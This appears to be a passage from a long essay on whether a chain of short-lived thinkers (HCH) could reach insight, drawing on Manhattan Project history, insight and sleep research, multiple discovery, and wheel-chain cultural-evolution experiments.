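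Relaxing the secrecy didn't keep everyone informed. By November 1943, Oppenheimer had warned that the laboratory had become so complicated that relations between its divisions were a problem. Within two months, a committee set up to communicate with other sites had to turn to communication inside Los Alamos. These colleagues shared a goal and were allowed to talk, so their difficulties fit Wentworth's argument that coordination is hard even when everyone means well.

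### What the numbers were for

The laboratory used IBM punched-card machines, designed for business accounts, to simulate an exploding bomb. A deck of cards recorded the state of the bomb at one instant. Operators passed the deck through about a dozen steps, such as adding or multiplying, to calculate the bomb's state a moment later, then repeated the process.

Before the machines arrived in April 1944, Feynman and two colleagues had people test the procedure with desk calculators. One person might only cube numbers, passing each result to the next person on an index card. Feynman recalls that this was much faster than having each person do every step, and that the group reached the speed predicted for the machines. People could therefore divide the work without knowing its purpose, once someone who knew the purpose had designed the procedure.

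The machine operators included young soldiers chosen for their technical ability, and nobody had told them what they were calculating. By Feynman's account, the group had finished only three problems in the nine months before he took over. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They became excited, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods, and the group finished nine problems in the next three months, which would be nine times the earlier rate.

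These figures are one participant's recollection, and historians at Los Alamos report a smaller increase. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, writes that the group finished eight problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines came. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, counts 12 from April to July 1945. The recollection and the historians' counts both give a rate of three a month after the lecture. But if the earlier rate was almost one a month, rather than the one every three months the participant recalled, output rose a little over threefold.

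Other changes may explain part of that rise. Stanley Frankel, who had run the group, became absorbed in making the machines do clever things, and Feynman replaced him in January 1945. Faster machines had come into use two months earlier. Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April 1945, after a month in which the group finished nothing, so some of the improvement may have been a recovery from that month. He attributes much of the gain to running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that fewer machines stood idle.

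But the operators invented the coloured-card system themselves, so the lecture may have helped them think of it. They had to see how work moved around the room to come up with the system, though they didn't need to know that the numbers described a bomb.

Another of their inventions depended on understanding the calculation. A mistake on one card affected only nearby cards in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after that. Instead of rerunning a whole deck of 50, the operators made a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake. The small deck went through the machines faster, so it could catch up with the main deck and replace the spoiled cards. Someone who only cubed numbers could not have noticed how mistakes spread. Feynman's lecture told the operators both what the war effort needed and what their numbers meant, so we can't separate the effects of motivation and understanding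 in his story.

The people with desk calculators never got such a lecture. One of them, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, knew that the work was connected with the war and involved a lot of mathematics, and asked no questions. The group was still useful throughout the war. When a simulated shock wave reached the boundary between two materials, the calculation became too complicated for the machines, and the group took over.

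Mary Frankel, the first supervisor of the hand-computing group at Los Alamos, broke each problem into simple operations, and the workers were told how many digits to keep. They could therefore benefit from some of the context behind a calculation without knowing it themselves. Lewis reports that *Critical Assembly*, a history of the laboratory by Lillian Hoddeson and her co-authors, argues that the theorists' skill at approximation was a key reason for the laboratory's speed. Someone who knows what a number is for can decide how precise it must be and pass on that decision in a few words, but the person doing the arithmetic can't tell whether the decision was right.

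### Uranium in the next room

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project separated uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Most of the staff didn't know what it was for. In Feynman's account, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited to help with measurements and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water. They intended to handle the purified material the same way.

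The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Uranium in solution can therefore start a chain reaction with far less than a bomb needs, about a hundredth as much by Feynman's rough estimate, and the radiation could kill people nearby.

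Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the whole plant, and Feynman found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The danger depended on how much uranium was close together, so a worker who knew only one of the rooms couldn't have judged it.

Groves's rule allowed workers to know what their jobs required, and these workers needed to know about slow neutrons. But only someone who knew both the physics and how the plant operated could realise this, and secrecy had kept that knowledge in different places. A worker in HCH who writes a subquestion also has to decide what the recipient needs to know. If she doesn't know that water matters, she won't mention it, and the recipient has no reason to ask.

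An officer wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. A colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained neutrons to a meeting of managers and engineers, who set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. The physics was elementary by Los Alamos standards, and engineers could learn enough from one talk to start work, so catching up was quick once somebody had seen that it was necessary.

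Feynman also tells a story in which ignorance helped. On a later visit, engineers showed him plans for a plant that was supposed to stay safe if any one valve stuck. He couldn't read the plans, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, expecting to hear that it was a window. The engineers traced the pipes and found that his question had exposed a flaw. He calls this luck, and the question helped only because the engineers understood the plant well enough to answer it.

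### An unpopular idea that became essential

Implosion is the closest thing to a conceptual insight in the Manhattan Project. To make a bomb explode, engineers have to bring enough uranium or plutonium together very quickly. The obvious method was a gun that fired one piece into another. Implosion instead meant surrounding the material with explosives and squeezing it inwards.

Scientists had discussed an early version of implosion in 1942 but paid it little attention. In April 1943, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer presented the first serious analysis, arguing that implosion would bring the material together faster than a gun could. Almost nobody else at the laboratory thought it was the better method. His colleagues had the context and had heard the argument, so secrecy didn't cause their doubts. The laboratory let him run a small programme of experiments in case the gun failed.

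That autumn, the mathematician John von Neumann came as a consultant and studied Neddermeyer's tests on metal cylinders. He was an expert on how materials flow under pressure and was already advising several other wartime research centres. He argued that more explosive, suitably shaped, could compress the core so much that the bomb would need less of its scarce fuel. This gave the laboratory's leaders a stronger reason to want implosion. It also shows a weakness in deciding in advance who needs to see what, because the person who learns the most from an experiment may work in another field.

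By the summer of 1944, Segrè's group had found that a gun-type plutonium bomb wouldn't work. The plutonium contained an isotope, plutonium-240, that splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons, which would start the chain reaction before the gun had brought the pieces together. The project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the following summer but enough plutonium for several, so it had to make implosion work.

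In August, the laboratory moved staff into a new explosives division under the chemist George Kistiakowsky and split its experimental physicists between the gun and implosion. By July 1945, nearly 35 per cent of its personnel were in the two main implosion divisions. The laboratory had ordered its punched-card machines for the gun but had used them for implosion since they arrived. The machines' results helped the theorists choose a solid plutonium core over a hollow one, and the test explosion that July confirmed the design.

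Openness probably doesn't explain all of this. Scientists in a strictly compartmentalized laboratory could still have reported the plutonium result to their director, since the finding was short and easy to state. Knowing about one another's work probably helped the scientists change jobs quickly, but many of the extra workers were soldiers of the kind who were not allowed at the colloquium. Neddermeyer's persistence seems at least as important as openness. He kept pursuing an unpopular idea for over a year, until others needed it. A worker who lives for a day would need a successor to continue the idea.

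### The spies at Los Alamos

Openness also carried the security risk that Groves feared. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. His case supports Groves's rule, because a scientist who knows what every group is doing can betray much more than one who knows a single component.

Los Alamos National Laboratory names three spies besides Fuchs: the physicist Theodore Hall, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. Greenglass and Seborer had jobs that usually kept people out of the colloquium, so closing it to the scientists as well wouldn't have stopped every leak.

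## Does insight in one person depend on time spent with the problem?

Neddermeyer spent over a year on implosion before others needed it, but he had the idea at the start, so that year doesn't show how long a person has to work on a problem before having an idea. If insight comes from one person's long contact with a problem, a chain of short-lived thinkers would break that contact at every handover.

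The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of insight after time spent with a problem in a 1908 essay about work he had done nearly thirty years earlier. For fifteen days he spent an hour or two a day at his desk trying to prove that functions of a certain kind couldn't exist. One night, after drinking black coffee, he lay awake while ideas collided in his mind, and by morning he had shown that some of these functions do exist. He then went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus in Coutances, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, carried on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

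Poincaré insisted that such flashes come only after days of deliberate effort that seems to have failed. He considered whether the rest had refreshed him, but thought it more likely that his mind had kept working unconsciously. In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas used accounts like this one to divide the process into four stages: preparation, incubation (time away from the problem), illumination (when the idea arrives) and verification. Short-lived thinkers can prepare and verify, but incubation is harder for them because the thinker who did the preparation is gone by the time the idea would arrive.

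Poincaré worked for an hour or two a day for fifteen days, which is only 15 to 30 hours, or two to four working days. He also had years of mathematical training, but copies of him would share it.

### Seeing the nine dots differently

In a classic puzzle, nine dots form a square of three rows and three columns, and the task is to connect them with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people assume the lines have to stay inside the square, which would take five lines. In the four-line solution, the first line starts at the bottom left dot and runs up the left column to a point one space above it. The second runs diagonally down through the middle dot of the top row and the middle dot of the right column, ending one space to the right of the bottom row. The third goes back along the bottom row to the start, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the top right dot.

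The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson explained such puzzles in terms of restructuring. People represent a new problem using past experience, and sometimes the representation excludes the solution. They try what it allows, fail, and stay stuck until they change the representation, in this case by dropping a rule that nobody had given them. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which only 6 per cent of people new to the puzzle solved it in the first minute.

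Ohlsson argues that failure is useful because it gives people a reason to doubt their assumptions. A newcomer who hasn't failed yet has less reason to doubt theirs. Notes could pass on what others learned from failing, but a hint may not be enough. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba found that people given the supposedly crucial clue to an insight puzzle didn't always solve it. One reply was that these puzzles require work beyond the insight.

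Some psychologists hold that restructuring needs a period of incubation and happens mostly unconsciously, so that people can describe it only afterwards. Macchi (2025) calls this the special process view. If it were true of all insight, short-lived thinkers would have great difficulty reaching insights. But some people restructure a problem without a break. Schönauer and colleagues had some groups try the nine-dot problem again immediately, and in those groups 20 to 31 per cent of the people who had not yet solved it did so within five more minutes.

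### No sense of getting warmer

A worker whose time is running out might at least tell the next one how close the solution is. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people know this. Every 15 seconds, volunteers marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how near they felt to an answer. Some of the problems were school algebra. Others were insight puzzles, such as this one: water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, so when is the lake half covered? (The answer is day 59.)

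During the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings climbed gradually for algebra but changed little for insight puzzles. The difference was moderate, averaging 0.35 on a scale where 1 would mean that ratings always rose more for algebra. An experiment with 19 people that used multistep puzzles instead of algebra gave 0.26. People were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with later success in algebra but only 0.08 for insight puzzles, which was indistinguishable from chance. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles but solved 34 per cent.

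A coordinator who gave extra time to whichever worker felt closest to a solution would therefore often choose badly. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, people's ratings of how close they felt rose more steadily before wrong answers than before right ones, so a report of steady progress could be a bad sign. The group's success rate on a puzzle was a much better predictor of whether someone would solve it than that person's own feelings, but an unsolved research problem has no such record.

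These findings are about what people feel, and people may still be making progress while their ratings stay flat. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. In a later experiment with magic tricks, warmth ratings did not differ between solutions that came suddenly and those that people worked out.

### Time away from the problem

Poincaré's bus ride is an anecdote, but many experiments have tested whether a break helps. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who takes a break does better than about 63 per cent of those who don't. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found an average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations across 52 studies.

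Breaks helped more with divergent thinking tasks, such as listing many uses for a brick (an effect size of 0.65), than with insight puzzles based on words or pictures. The large effect therefore comes from tasks that require little restructuring. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand, and less when they spent the break on something demanding. For word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

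The finding about preparation poses the biggest problem for short-lived thinkers, since it suggests that a break helps more after a longer first attempt. But it comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and the first attempts were short by the standards of research.

### Sleeping on a hidden rule

The result for sleep is more dramatic but unreliable. *Sleep inspires insight* (Wagner, Gais and colleagues, 2004) used a tedious number task with a hidden shortcut. Each problem is a string of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9. You combine the first two digits, then combine the result with the next digit, and so on. Two equal digits give the same digit, and two different ones give the third. For example, 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 produces the results 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9. The last result is the answer. Nobody told the participants that the last three results always repeat the three before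 them in reverse order. The second result is therefore always the answer, and anyone who notices this can stop there.

*Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes the design in full. The 106 students did 90 practice problems and then up to 300 more. Of the 22 who slept for eight hours between the two sessions, 13 (59 per cent) found the rule. In each of the other four groups, which had 20 or 22 members, only five people found it. Two of those groups spent the eight hours awake, and two had no break. One of the groups without a break did everything in the morning after sleeping, so being rested was not enough, and people had to have started the task before they slept.

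Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from deep sleep in people who had already picked up the pattern without knowing it, as their faster responses to the predictable digits showed. If this is right, a handover would lose this unconscious knowledge, because people can't write down a pattern they don't know they have noticed.

Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave people the same kind of number task and a 20-minute rest in a dark room. Each person held an object that would fall and wake them if they dozed off. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, used this procedure with a different task. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and partway through, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the correct answer. Both teams excluded people who had found the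 rule before resting.

| State reached during the rest | Found the rule, Lacaux and colleagues | Found the rule, Löwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Lightest sleep (stage N1) only | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Somewhat deeper sleep (stage N2) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The two experiments contradict each other about which kind of sleep helps. Löwe and colleagues predicted in advance that they would confirm the benefit of the lightest sleep, but they didn't. The tasks differed, which may explain the conflict. The researchers couldn't randomly assign who fell asleep or how deeply in either experiment, so sleepers and non-sleepers may have differed in other ways. In an earlier study, 49 of 99 people who did the dot task without a break found the rule, a proportion not far below that of people who rested awake.

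Attempts to repeat the 2004 result have mostly been disappointing. *Schizotypy and Performance on an Insight Problem-Solving Task* tested 120 people online and found no benefit from sleep. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, four of 22 people found the rule after a quiet night and nobody did after staying awake, a difference small enough to be chance. Schönauer and colleagues mention one study in which sleep helped young people but not older ones, and another in which Wagner's own team didn't get the high success rate again. They add that none of these researchers reported precautions against influencing participants through their own expectations.

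In their own experiment, Schönauer and colleagues kept the experimenters out of the room. They asked 77 people to explain magic tricks and solve the nine-dot puzzle and two others. Some people spent three hours asleep or awake between their first and second attempts, while others slept or stayed awake before seeing the problems. On the second attempt, every group solved between 19 and 22 per cent of the tricks it had missed, and breaks did not reliably affect success on the puzzles either. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and first attempts of about a minute may have been too short for people to get stuck.

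Sleep seems to help with some tasks, but the evidence doesn't justify a general rule that insight needs a night's sleep. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021) reports that sleep helped people solve a problem in a video game.

### Would a newcomer do as well?

Psychologists agree more about whether breaks help than about why. *Creativity*, a review, lists four explanations: people recover from fatigue, they become less fixated on wrong ideas, something in their surroundings provides a clue, or their minds keep working on the problem unconsciously. These explanations predict different results if someone else takes over after the break.

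| Why the break helps | How a newcomer should do | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| The solver gets some rest | As well | The newcomer is tired too |
| A wrong approach fades | As well or better | The newcomer brings the same wrong approach |
| A mind primed by failure notices a chance clue | Worse | Notes make the newcomer equally alert to the clue |
| Work continues unconsciously | Worse | The newcomer also gets time away after learning the problem |

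The second row seems to favour HCH, but less so when the thinkers are copies of one person. Past experience leads people to imagine a boundary around the nine dots. A fresh copy of someone who is stuck would probably imagine the same boundary, then read notes full of attempts that stay within it. A different person, or a copy told to question a specific assumption, has a better chance of drawing outside it.

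There is some evidence for each of the main explanations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The incubation effect of creative thinking*, point out that if forgetting is what helps, longer breaks should help more, and Schönauer and colleagues cite evidence that they do. But forgetting can't explain the whole effect. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people had to think of new uses for objects. A break helped more if it came straight after the instructions, before they had started and had any wrong approach to forget. This suggests unconscious work, but of a kind that a newcomer could also do if told the question and allowed to wait before starting.

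Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, came closer to observing such work as it happened. Twenty people, most of whom often knew when they were dreaming, failed to solve several puzzles, each with its own soundtrack. During the night the researchers played half of the soundtracks, which made people dream more about those puzzles. The people whose dreams changed in this way later solved more of those puzzles than of the others. Rest can't explain this difference, because the same people attempted both sets. However, the researchers found the effect on solving in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. The sleepers were also told to keep working on the puzzles in their dreams, so the work may not have been unconscious.

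The sleep experiments also allow a rough comparison between people who return to a problem and people who are new to it. In the 2004 study, 25 per cent of the rested students who did everything in one sitting succeeded, compared with 59 per cent of those who practised, slept and returned. Those who returned after eight hours awake did no better than the newcomers. In the experiment with magic tricks, returning made no difference, with or without sleep. But in both experiments the newcomers had as much practice as everyone else and no predecessor's notes to read, so neither reproduces a handover from one person to another.

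Even if returning to a problem does help, using more people might help as much. If each newcomer has an independent one-in-four chance, the chance that at least one of three finds the rule is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent, almost the same as for one person who sleeps on it. But copies of one thinker wouldn't have independent chances. Verleger and colleagues describe a version without a break in which six of 26 people found the rule. Those six already showed different brain activity from the others during the first set of problems, before anyone had found the rule. If success depends on how a person approaches the task from the start, three copies of someone with the wrong approach may all fail.

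Writing notes for a successor may itself hinder insight. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks asked people to think aloud as they worked on problems. According to *Generative insight* (Smith, Chandolia and colleagues, 2025), this helped with analytic problems but made people worse at insight problems. If writing has the same effect, workers might do better to write their notes at the end of a turn than to keep a running commentary.

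### Darwin's fifteen months

Laboratory puzzles take minutes, and a newcomer needs little more than the instructions to attempt them. Researchers can use them to isolate the moment of restructuring, but not the years of learning that may come before it in research. Some sudden ideas need very little time. When Smith and colleagues asked students to list things such as uses for bricks, the ideas that came as a surprise followed pauses of about 15 seconds on average, compared with nine seconds for the rest. This finding may not apply to scientists who think of new theories.

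Charles Darwin's notebooks record insight over a longer period. In his autobiography, Darwin recalled that in 1838 he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population for amusement. It struck him at once that in the struggle for existence, favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear. By then he had spent fifteen months collecting facts about how species change.

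The psychologist Howard Gruber studied the notebooks from those months for *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found that the process was much more gradual. Darwin began in the summer of 1837 with a theory that simple living particles arise spontaneously and develop into higher forms. He drew a branching tree to show how species might be related, gave up the particle theory and tried other explanations. In some passages he came close to natural selection without using it. He didn't treat the Malthus entry of 28 September 1838 as a triumph, and the next day he wrote about the sexual curiosity of monkeys. He needed months more to work out what the idea implied. The suddenness of the insight in his autobiography seems to be partly an error of memory. Poincaré's account calls for caution for the same reason, since he was looking back over almost as many years.

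Gruber's account partly supports both sides. If the theory grew through many small steps that each left a trace on paper, then perhaps different people could have taken those steps. This fits Zhu's view that difficult insights are chains of easier ones. But Malthus's essay had been in print for forty years when Darwin read it, and its many other readers had not drawn his conclusion. Darwin was ready for it because he had spent over a year on the problem, after five years of observation on the *Beagle*. He is an example of the primed mind in the third row of the table, and his clue came from a book on another subject.

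A large enough tree could give each copy one book and the question of how species change, but the copy given Malthus would still have to recognise what human population had to do with the origin of species.

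## Do discoveries depend on particular minds or on what a community already knows?

Nearly twenty years after Darwin, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace also arrived at natural selection through Malthus. In February 1858, he was collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago when he fell ill with fever. As he later told it, he remembered Malthus's essay, which he had read about twelve years before, and worked out most of the theory within two hours. He wrote it up over the next few evenings and posted it to Darwin, who had not yet published his own theory. Darwin told a friend that Wallace could hardly have written a better summary of Darwin's own 1842 sketch. That July, the Linnean Society in London heard papers by both men.

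Sociologists call this a multiple discovery. Such cases seem encouraging for HCH because they suggest an idea can come from what a community already knows, without depending on any one mind. But Wallace's two hours followed more than ten years of interest in how species arise, including four years of collecting in the Amazon and nearly four in Asia.

### From 148 cases to a general claim

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, they said the list could be much longer. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 such cases, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. Merton (1963) observed that people of every political persuasion had been pointing out such cases for a century and a half, so the pattern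 itself had been noticed independently more than once.

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) made the much stronger claim that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his reasons was that scientists usually drop a project when they see its result in print, so nobody hears about the second discovery they were working towards. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people rediscovered them without having seen his papers, including the law relating current to voltage, which Georg Ohm published in 1827, more than 40 years after Cavendish's experiments. Cavendish therefore wasn't indispensable, but physicists might have had the law decades sooner if he had published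 it.

Merton still believed in genius, which he saw as one person doing the work of many other scientists. He and Elinor Barber went through about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made, and it took about 30 other scientists to make them. HCH proposes a similar exchange, with many thinkers in place of one. But Kelvin's counterparts included Helmholtz and Rayleigh, and all of them had more than a day to think.

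### Discovery as a lottery

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of discovery. He argues that scientists combine ideas partly at random, and that talent, logic and the spirit of the times matter mainly because they help or hinder that process.

Suppose 100 people independently attempt a discovery and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. The average number of successes is then μ = 1, and the chance of exactly *k* successes is very close to

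P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / *k*!

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare events happen when there are many opportunities. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared it with Merton's cases, assuming 1,000 possible discoveries and an average of one success for each.

| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Expected out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
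| 0 | 37% | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 37% | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 18% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.1% | 1 | 8 |

The total of 1,000 is arbitrary, so only the proportions between the rows test the model. They fit well for two to four discoverers. The last row fits badly, probably because some discoveries are much easier to make than others. The first two rows are the most interesting, but they can't be checked against Merton's data, because nobody can count discoveries that never happened and Merton wasn't collecting those made only once.

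If the model is right, multiples can occur even if discoveries aren't inevitable. With an average of one success each, more than a third of possible discoveries never happen. If discoveries were close to inevitable, with an average of five successes each, fewer than 1 per cent would never happen, and cases with four or five discoverers would be more common than cases with two. In Merton's collection, pairs outnumber groups of four by ten to one. But large groups could also be rare because news of a discovery stops other people from completing their own, even if the discovery was bound to happen.

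The model also can't distinguish many people with small chances from a few with large ones. Ten gifted people with a 10 per cent chance each would leave 35 per cent of discoveries unmade, make 39 per cent once, 19 per cent twice and 6 per cent three times. A hundred people with a 1 per cent chance each would produce almost the same figures. A list of multiples therefore can't show whether discovery needs rare minds, which is what somebody building HCH would most like to know. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one person wouldn't be.

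### How often scientists duplicate each other now

Lists like Merton's contain only the duplicates that somebody noticed. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better record in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that these researchers normally submit each finished model to a shared database, where it usually stays confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had solved closely related proteins without knowing about each other's results. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins, close to a 1974 estimate by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom.

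In the Poisson model, that rate corresponds to an average of about 0.06 successes per protein instead of 1. The true average is probably higher, because a team that gave up when a rival published is not counted as a second success. The figure is also weak evidence about conceptual insight, because everybody in the field can name a protein whose shape is unknown, while nobody before Darwin could have listed natural selection as something to find.

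### When two discoveries count as the same

All these counts depend on deciding whether two people found the same thing. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people who arrived at parts of the idea of energy conservation between about 1830 and 1850. He concluded that hardly any two of them had the same idea, and that they seem to agree only because we know the theory that came later. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that some discoveries fit the pattern of multiple discovery much better than others.

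Darwin's and Wallace's theories also differed in detail, though they were the same in outline. Darwin reasoned from the way breeders change pigeons and dogs, whereas Wallace argued in his essay that domestic animals are a poor guide to what happens in the wild. Historians still disagree about whether Wallace meant competition between individuals, as Darwin did, or between whole varieties. The differences between the theories reflect what each man had spent his time on.

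A third man, the Scottish landowner Patrick Matthew, had already outlined natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book on growing timber for warships. Almost nobody noticed, and he didn't develop the idea or show biologists what it could explain. A tree of short-lived workers could lose an idea in the same way if the worker who received it didn't know what it was for.

### Preparation that the counts leave out

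When several people make the same discovery independently, that is good evidence that science didn't depend on any one of them. But everyone in the usual examples had prepared for the work, so these cases don't show that people with little time could do it. The critics described in *Final Multiple Discovery* make much the same point when they stress education, focus and the prepared mind.

The preparation can be shorter than a career. Newton began serious study of mathematics in 1664 and had the essentials of calculus by late 1666. Leibniz knew little advanced mathematics when he reached Paris in 1672 and had his own version of calculus by the end of 1675. Both men were exceptionally quick and still needed two or three years. HCH could use copies of someone who had already done this preparation, but somebody has to choose that person, and nobody knows which preparation will matter for a problem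 in a field that doesn't exist yet.

### A faster wheel

An experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues provides better evidence for short-lived contributors. Students in France tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Keeping the weights near the axle increases the wheel's speed by making it easier to spin. Unbalancing the wheel can give it a faster start, but moving a weight outwards to do this also makes the wheel harder to spin.

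Seventy students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts in a session of about 20 minutes, and everyone after the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, and the maximum was about 154.

After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and, for each pair, chose the faster wheel or answered "no difference". The first generation averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.47, compared with 3.33 expected from guessing. The students' understanding apparently hadn't improved over the generations, even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

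Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about how easily the wheel spins, 17 got one about balance, and only six got one that covered both. The other 18 theories were useless. Compared with students who had no theory, those who inherited half of the explanation understood that half better and the other half worse. They had mostly tried wheels that fitted their theory, so they rarely saw the effect of the other factor.

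This chain of brief workers did much better than Ought's programming relay, partly because the students had almost nothing to catch up on. Each successor needed only eight numbers and two speeds, and testing on the track showed clearly how well each attempt worked. A mistake couldn't go unnoticed for 41 turns, as one did in the relay.

### Did the students really learn nothing?

Other researchers doubt that understanding stayed the same. François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Lyon. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by one of the team, explains that "no difference" was never the right answer on the original test, so students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have lost marks unfairly. The Lyon team wrote new tests without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed. It rose again in their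 later experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again. Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to speed, but the theories people wrote improved over the first four generations, by about 0.4 points per generation on a four-point scale. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original kind of test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

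Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, avoided the argument about tests by including a task with nothing to understand. In two experiments with 900 people, some chains adjusted a simulated wheel, others moved four unlabelled sliders that followed the same physics, and a third group moved sliders whose rewards the researchers had assigned at random, so no theory could help them. In the first experiment, the third group's rewards still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, out of a possible 40 pence per attempt, compared with 1.6 pence for people whose sliders followed the physics.

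So a chain can improve something just by keeping lucky changes and dropping unlucky ones. Understanding also helped, since people with a pattern to learn earned more overall. In the second experiment, their advantage came mainly from the first three generations and then levelled off, because a rough theory is less useful for refining a design that already works. Knowing that the sliders represented a wheel did not affect performance.

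### What inherited theories do to a search

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested the effect of inherited theories directly in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*. They gave 160 people one of four theories about the wheel, and another 40 people no theory. Everyone then had five attempts. People given a misleading theory tried as many different arrangements as everyone else, but they searched among the wrong ones. At the end, 30 per cent of them still believed the theory, although they had received accurate feedback from the wheel every time.

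Engineers can make the same mistake. Designers of early jet engines attached the turbine blades at a point that let heat reach the disc holding them, so they had to make the disc from heavier, more expensive steel. Derex and colleagues report that almost ten years passed before anyone solved the problem by moving the attachment point. In HCH, a note explaining why something works can therefore do harm as well as good, and it may be worth hiding the notes from a few workers.

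Notes can also go out of date. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), 1,093 people played a fishing game and left advice for later players. More successful players' advice was more likely to reach the next generation. When each bait kept catching the same fish, 95.5 per cent of the final messages mentioned bait and 23.6 per cent mentioned which fish to aim for. When the baits changed in every generation, 78.7 per cent mentioned which fish to aim for. Such advice is more useful when baits change, but many players added facts about bait that no longer held, and only the groups with stable baits became more successful over time. Research is more like the changing game, because each result can alter what is worth trying next.

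### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) that people with limited abilities produce impressive inventions through luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. In their theory, the rate of invention depends less on individual brilliance than on how many people exchange ideas, how accurately they copy one another and how much their ideas vary.

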